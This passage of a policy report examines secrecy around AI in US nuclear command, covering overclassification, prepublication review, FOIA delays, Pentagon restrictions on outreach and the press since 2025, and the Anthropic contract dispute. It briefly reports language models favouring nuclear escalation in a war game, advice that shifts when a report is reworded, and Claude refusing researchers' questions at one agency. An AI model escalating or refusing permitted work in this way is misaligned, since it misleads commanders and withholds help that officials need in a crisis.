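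This avoids clearing more AI experts, who might still lack access to the relevant compartment. Participants don't need to reveal anything about their own systems. An officer who learns that a language model may change its advice when a report is reworded can test for this back at work, on whatever tool the office uses. The test doesn't require the skills of an AI engineer, which five days would be too short to teach.

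Officials risk learning about AI mainly from companies that hope to sell it to them. Foundation funding for the programme helps, but officials who visit a developer's office will still hear the developer's view of what its product can do. It would help to include independent researchers with examples of failures in any such visit.

So far the evidence of impact is limited to attendance and discussion. The institute is continuing the programme and taking applications for a second group until 8 January 2027. *IST at STRATCOM* (Cortino, 2026) reports that the institute's staff also discussed their findings on AI with practitioners at STRATCOM's 2026 symposium. Evidence of influence would be a test that STRATCOM adopted or a requirement that it changed as a result, but a participant who brought that about might not be free to mention it.

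### What insiders and outsiders each miss

Officials who have worked inside nuclear command can object that outsiders worry about the wrong things, and they can cite the recent legislation as a good example. Public debate focuses on machines that launch missiles on their own, which nearly everyone in government already rejects. Congress has now drafted a ban on such machines, but the draft barely addresses software that assesses warnings or recommends options. Austin Long, who used to work for the Joint Staff, expects only a modest risk of false alarms from AI compared with the present warning system. He may know something about that system that makes the usual fears look exaggerated.

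But not all the outside specialists made this mistake. Participants in the 2026 FAS meeting thought decision support could pose extreme risk, and Shanahan, a retired insider, worries about how AI changes what commanders believe. The idea that a machine might launch nuclear weapons is easier to explain to voters and write into law. The objection therefore applies more to the public debate than to the research.

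Outsiders can also reply that a clearance gives a person access to only some classified information. If each of two secret programmes admits one cleared engineer in ten, and the admissions are unrelated, only one cleared engineer in a hundred can look at both. People who each know one programme very well could therefore miss a flaw in software that the two share.

Compartments have kept information from people with high clearances before. For years the military kept Pentagon civilians with the highest clearances from seeing the details of the nuclear war plan. In the late 1980s a Pentagon civilian, Franklin Miller, led a detailed examination of the plan and found that the officers who chose the targets had applied the civilians' guidance in ways the civilians never intended.

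An outsider's guess about a particular system may still be wrong, and someone who can't see either programme is less able to find the flaw than someone who can see one of them. The outsider has a smaller advantage, because nobody has told them the two programmes are separate subjects and they may think to ask whether both use the same software. A congressional committee can put that question to its auditors, as a House committee did after the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. The auditors can look at both programmes, even if they have to leave part of the answer out of the public report.

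## What holds back public discussion

Congress can send auditors into secret programmes, but everyone else depends on what officials release and what former insiders are willing to explain. Officials and former insiders both share less than the law allows. Some people who could contribute also stay out of the discussion for reasons unrelated to secrecy.

### Overclassification

Official reviewers have complained for seventy years that the government marks harmless information as secret. In 1956 a Pentagon committee under Charles Coolidge, a former assistant defense secretary, found that overclassification had reached "serious proportions". A Defense Science Board task force suggested in 1970 that the Pentagon could cut its secret scientific and technical information by as much as 90 percent. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan's commission on secrecy called in 1997 for a law to govern the whole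 classification system, but Congress never passed one. In 2004 the 9/11 Commission blamed security rules for encouraging overclassification. That same year Carol Haave, a Pentagon security official, told a House subcommittee that the rate of overclassification might be about half.

These percentages are guesses, though by people who had seen many secrets, and none is specifically about nuclear command. The usual explanation for overclassification is more convincing than the percentages. An official who releases something harmful may lose their career, while one who marks a dull fact Secret has little to fear, even though Obama's order allows penalties for that too. Officials also have a good reason to be cautious, since they can release a fact later but can't take back a mistaken release.

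Reviewers can withhold information that is already public. In 2006 the National Security Archive found that they had blacked out the number of American missiles in charts from 1971. The defense secretary of the time had published those charts, which showed 1,000 Minuteman and 54 Titan missiles.

Overclassification probably hides reassuring facts about AI as well as worrying ones. If an officer marks a maintenance tool Secret because it checks missile parts, outsiders may hear only that a missile base uses AI and imagine something much worse.

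### Review of former officials' writing

People who used to run the systems are best placed to correct outsiders, but many of them have to submit their writing for review before publication. This can delay an article for months or discourage them from starting it. The Supreme Court endorsed this arrangement in *Snepp v. United States* (1980). Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had published a book on the fall of Saigon without submitting it. The government did not claim in court that the book contained secrets, but the justices still let it take all his earnings from it.

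Five former officials challenged the prepublication review system in 2019, arguing that its rules were vague and let reviewers favour some writers over others. A federal appeals court ruled against them in 2021, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case the next year. Mark Esper, a former defense secretary, had more success when he sued in November 2021 over cuts to his memoir. He dropped the case within three months, after the Pentagon withdrew many of the cuts. A retired warning officer who isn't famous and has no lawyer can't expect the same treatment.

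James Doyle, a political scientist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, published an article in 2013 in favour of abolishing nuclear weapons. The laboratory's reviewers had found nothing classified in it, but other officials then decided that it was classified. Doyle lost his job in 2014. The laboratory called this a layoff, but he regarded it as punishment.

Prepublication review has a reasonable purpose, since authors may not realise that a fact they have known for years is still sensitive. Shanahan and Austin Long both worked inside the system and still publish on AI and nuclear command, but nobody knows how many articles review has deterred other former officials from writing.

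### Refusals, exemptions and delay

An official can also protect information by refusing to say whether it exists. Lawyers call this a "Glomar response", after the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship the CIA used in 1974 to raise part of a sunken Soviet submarine. When a journalist asked for related records, the agency would neither confirm nor deny having any. In 1976 a court accepted that such an answer could be lawful if the agency justified it.

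Refusing to comment protects secrets only if officials also refuse when the truth is harmless. If STRATCOM denied using language models in eight of its programmes and declined to comment on two, everyone would know which two to investigate. A blanket refusal avoids this problem, but it also prevents STRATCOM from correcting a story about a machine that doesn't exist.

Officials can be barred from discussing a secret even after it has become public. *Why the U.S. should start telling the whole truth about Israeli nukes* (Burr, Lawless and Sokolski, 2024) describes a secret order that forbids American officials to acknowledge Israel's nuclear weapons. By 2024, two elected Israeli politicians had referred to the weapons in public. An American official who wanted to discuss how AI might affect a crisis in the Middle East would still have to leave out Israel's nuclear weapons.

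The Freedom of Information Act gives agencies 20 working days to answer a request, but STRATCOM took about two years to release its testing instruction to the Nautilus Institute. Several of the Act's nine exemptions could also apply to AI in nuclear command. They cover classified information, information that another statute protects, confidential business information, and advice that officials give one another before a decision.

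The exemption for internal advice may frustrate policy researchers most. FAS wanted officials to compare AI with simpler ways of gaining time. A memo making that comparison might contain no technical secrets, but the agency could still withhold it on the grounds that officials write more frankly when they don't expect publication. A requester can sue, but this takes money and more time.

### The price of a clearance

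AI specialists could avoid some of these obstacles by getting a clearance, but they can't apply on their own. An agency or contractor has to sponsor them, and non-citizens are almost always ineligible, which rules out many of the AI researchers who work in the United States. In late 2024 a Top Secret case took about eight months on average, long enough for AI developers to release several new models. The government pays for the investigation, which costs a few thousand dollars, but the employer may have to wait for the clearance before the specialist can do the job.

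Security clearance checks exist because one disloyal employee can do enormous damage. But a specialist who gets a clearance to advise the government usually agrees to have later writing reviewed, so the public may lose a critic who could have written freely.

### New restrictions since 2025

Since 2025, the Pentagon has made contact with outsiders harder, mostly through rules that apply whether or not the information is secret. In March 2025 it ended its social science programme and cancelled 91 studies, expecting to save about $30 million in the first year. The cuts included the Minerva Research Initiative, which had paid universities to study the social and political side of security. Experiments on how people use AI advice in a crisis need similar funding.

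In July 2025 the Pentagon withdrew senior officers and officials from the Aspen Security Forum, an annual conference, and halted appearances at think-tank events while it vetted each invitation. It wanted to avoid lending the department's name to events that "run counter to the values of this administration", according to The Hill's *Pentagon halts participation in research, think tank events*. This reason is political, and the Pentagon did not present it as a way to protect secrets. Officials were still working out the criteria when Military.com reported on the change in *Pentagon Wants to Ban Officials from Participating in Forums Deemed Anti-Trump* (2025).

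Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later set conditions for appearances at all events that the US government doesn't organise. His memo still did not list the banned events, according to Harici's *Pentagon tightens rules for officials speaking at think tank events*, which relays a Politico report. The limits have also affected trade conferences. Inside Defense's *Army officials pull out of Defense News conference after 'disapproval' from OSD* reported that Army officials pulled out of one run by the newspaper Defense News.

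The FAS workshop took place in February 2025, five months before these limits. Pentagon officials would now need approval to attend a similar one. STRATCOM's own symposium is a government event, so think-tank staff could still talk to practitioners there in 2026. The rules therefore probably harm established institutes less than new researchers who have no contacts yet.

In September 2025 the Pentagon told news organisations to pledge not to gather information, even unclassified information, unless officials had authorised its release, according to Michigan Public's *U.S. judge rules against Pentagon restrictions on press coverage* (2026). The New York Times sued, and on 20 March 2026 a federal judge struck down major parts of the policy. He concluded that one purpose of the policy was "to weed out disfavored journalists" (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, 2026).

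Three days later the Pentagon issued a revised policy requiring escorts for all journalists in the building. The judge rejected that too, but an appeals court let the escorts continue during the appeal. The Pentagon argued that reporters who walked around alone could "observe activity patterns" and pick up sensitive information. The Times replied that the Pentagon had offered no evidence for this. Judge Michelle Childs wrote in a dissent that reporters can hardly speak candidly with staff while an escort is "looming over their shoulders" (quoted in The Spokesman-Review, *Pentagon can temporarily require escorts for journalists*). The court again left the rule in place in July, by two votes to one (CBS News, *Appeals court keeps in place Pentagon's escort policy for reporters*, 2026). It heard further arguments on 16 November, when one judge said the department had dressed a wolf "up in sheep's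 clothing" (Dreid, *Media Escort Rule 'Wolf In Sheep's Clothing'*, 2026).

The US government began withholding warhead numbers earlier, and administrations of both parties have done it. The Obama administration published the size of the US stockpile in 2010. The first Trump administration stopped doing so, and the Biden administration resumed in 2021 but then withheld the figure until July 2024, as Truthout's *As tensions rise globally, experts call for more nuclear transparency* recounts.

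| Restriction | Position at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|
| End of Pentagon social science funding, March 2025 | No public sign of a revival |
| Vetting of officials' appearances, July 2025 | No reported repeal; a later memo extended the rules |
| Press pledge, September 2025 | Major parts struck down in March 2026; appeal pending |
| Escorts for reporters, March 2026 | In force during the appeal |
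| Withholding of warhead numbers | The last official count appears to be 3,748, for September 2023 |

### Contracts with AI companies

The contract and the terms of use partly determine what the military may do with a company's AI model. The company may keep both confidential even if the work is unclassified, and officials can cite the exemption for business information when someone requests these documents. Companies have ordinary reasons for confidentiality, since disclosure could reveal their prices and methods to a rival.

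The public learned more than usual in 2026 because Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over how the military could use Claude. In late 2024 Anthropic had become the first major AI developer with a deal to work on classified US military networks. It refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said its contracts had never included either use. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but its spokesman did not explain what that covered, according to Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon’s demands* (2026).

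The Pentagon and Anthropic disagree about what was said in one conversation. According to a defence official, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, asked whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a nuclear missile heading for the United States, and Amodei answered, in effect, that it could call the company and work it out. Anthropic called this "patently false" and said it had agreed to missile defence work. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026) gives both versions and puts the meeting in January. Albergotti's *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (2026) puts the exchange in early December and describes hypersonic missiles. Michael later connected the argument to Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile defence, according to SecurityWeek's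 *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*. Shooting down a missile is a different decision from firing one, so none of these accounts shows whether Claude has any role in nuclear command.

OpenAI published part of its contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War*, which quotes a clause allowing "all lawful purposes", subject to the law, operational requirements and safety protocols. The company runs its models in the cloud with its own safety software, and says this lets it verify that nobody crosses its red lines. Readers can examine the wording of the clause, but they have to rely on the company's account of the checks.

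In March 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two statutes so that it could bar military contractors from using Claude. In the lawsuits that followed, the government showed that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would breach its terms (Steptoe, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA*, 2026). It also dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivery (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). These details matter to anyone who studies military AI, because a tool that refuses to answer in a crisis can be dangerous.

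The contract terms remain unclear. On 20 November Michael said on television that they prohibited battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which is a weak source because it is a repost. Anthropic had described only two exclusions, and said in February that the military was already using Claude to plan operations. Both descriptions could be accurate if different contracts have different terms, but outsiders would need the full texts to check.

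The courts also disagreed about why the Pentagon acted. In August a California judge called the designation under one statute "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's public advocacy (Mondaq, 2026, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on 20 November.

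Other companies may decide it is safer to say nothing about the limits they set. There is no public evidence yet that any company has done so because of this case, and OpenAI's decision to publish a clause suggests that a public dispute can also lead to openness.

### Two professions and one distracting question

Few people understand both nuclear strategy and AI. Michael Horowitz co-wrote four of the studies described in earlier sections, oversaw policy on AI weapons in the Biden administration, and is one of the experts the Inquirer quotes on the Anthropic dispute. His work is good, but when a field relies so much on a few people, there are few others to check their work.

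The two professions also use the same words differently.

| Word | To a nuclear planner | To an AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Procedures that make crews carry out valid orders and no others | Measures that stop a model from doing harm even if it tries to |
| Stability | Neither side gains by striking first | A model gives similar answers to similar inputs |
| Confidence | An analyst's judgement of the evidence | A number that a model attaches to its output |

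A contractor who promises "high confidence" and "stability" could satisfy both groups without either learning how the other understood those terms. Exchange programmes help, but they are small.

Public debate also keeps returning to machines that launch missiles by themselves, a possibility officials can easily rule out. A senior defence official told the Washington Post, in a report carried by the Inquirer, that a human stays in the loop on all decisions about whether to use nuclear weapons, and that "no policy under consideration" would give that decision to AI. In the same article, Paul Dean of the Nuclear Threat Initiative asked how far AI would affect the human's decision, which is much harder to answer.

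News coverage makes the imbalance worse. The same article reports that leading language models "quickly favored launching warheads" in Payne's war game, whose rules rewarded escalation. It is harder to interest editors and readers in a story about software that changes the order of options in a briefing.

### The case for restraint

Some secrecy is justified. If a researcher published an input that fools a particular warning program, an attacker could use it at once, while the military might need years to replace the software. Researchers who find a flaw in a commercial program often tell the company and publish about 90 days later, when a fix usually exists. That delay would be too short for nuclear command systems. The Pentagon's scheme for reporting flaws covers systems that the public can reach, not closed networks.

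Ambiguity can also help deterrence. Acton (2012) complains in *Transparency and Strategic Stability* that few people in disarmament debates ask whether transparency is desirable at all. A state with a small arsenal may depend on hiding its missiles, because an enemy that knew their number and locations might try to destroy them all. Similarly, an enemy that knew which evidence AI warning software weighed most heavily would know which evidence to fake.

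If the United States is open about its nuclear arsenal, its rivals may not follow. The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, asked why the United States should publish its warhead total when Russia doesn't report its short-range weapons and China is even more secretive. The objection is fair, since neither country began publishing a full count in the years after the United States did so in 2010.

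However, secrecy is also dangerous because ambiguity about arsenals and plans leads rivals to assume the worst, according to *Nuclear secrecy does not equal nuclear security, says analyst Matt Korda*. The Federation of American Scientists made the same argument against the first Trump administration in *Pentagon Slams Door On Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Transparency*, and added that the decision to withhold stockpile information weakened American complaints about Russian and Chinese secrecy.

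Soviet secrecy was one reason the United States built so many nuclear missiles during the Cold War. In the late 1950s the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about his missiles but kept their number secret. American intelligence overestimated the force, and John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on the supposed "missile gap". In September 1961, after satellites had photographed Soviet sites, analysts cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 intercontinental missile launchers. The United States still built 1,000 Minuteman missiles, a decision also influenced by domestic politics and rivalry between the armed services.

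Secrecy about AI could lead nuclear rivals to misjudge each other. Suppose two rivals use software only to sort sensor data, but neither says so. Planners on each side hear rumours about AI in nuclear command, assume the other side can launch faster than it really can, and shorten their own procedures to keep up. Each government could instead announce that an officer always sees sensor data that hasn't passed through the software. The rival couldn't inspect the command post to check, but it could compare this specific promise with its own intelligence.

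The arguments for secrecy and openness often concern different facts, so they conflict less than they seem to. The Peace Research Institute Frankfurt (2004) proposed releasing some of the warhead information that arms control needs, while keeping secret anything that would help someone build a bomb. Information about nuclear command could be divided similarly, with flaws in a particular program kept secret and rules about who decides made public. It is harder to say whether error rates should be public, since a low one might reassure a rival and a high one might encourage an attacker.

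### Writing about weaknesses safely

To avoid helping an enemy, researchers mostly write about classes of failure. They can use invented numbers to show what a shared software fault would do, without identifying any real sensors. They can use cases that engineers dealt with long ago, such as the faulty chip of 1980. They can also test public models and publish the method, as Jensen and colleagues did. Designers can still learn what to avoid from such work, and it gives an enemy little.

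It helps to ask whether the argument would fail without a given technical detail. A paper on automation bias needs to explain how often the automated advice was wrong and how people responded, but not the layout of a real command post. Judge Warren applied much the same test to Morland's hydrogen bomb article in 1979.

If a researcher describes a problem only in general terms, an official can always answer that the real system doesn't have it, and the researcher can't prove otherwise. A researcher who happens to find a specific flaw could describe the general problem in public and give the details privately to the responsible agency or to congressional staff with the right clearances. Someone with access could then check the official's answer, although the researcher may never hear the result.
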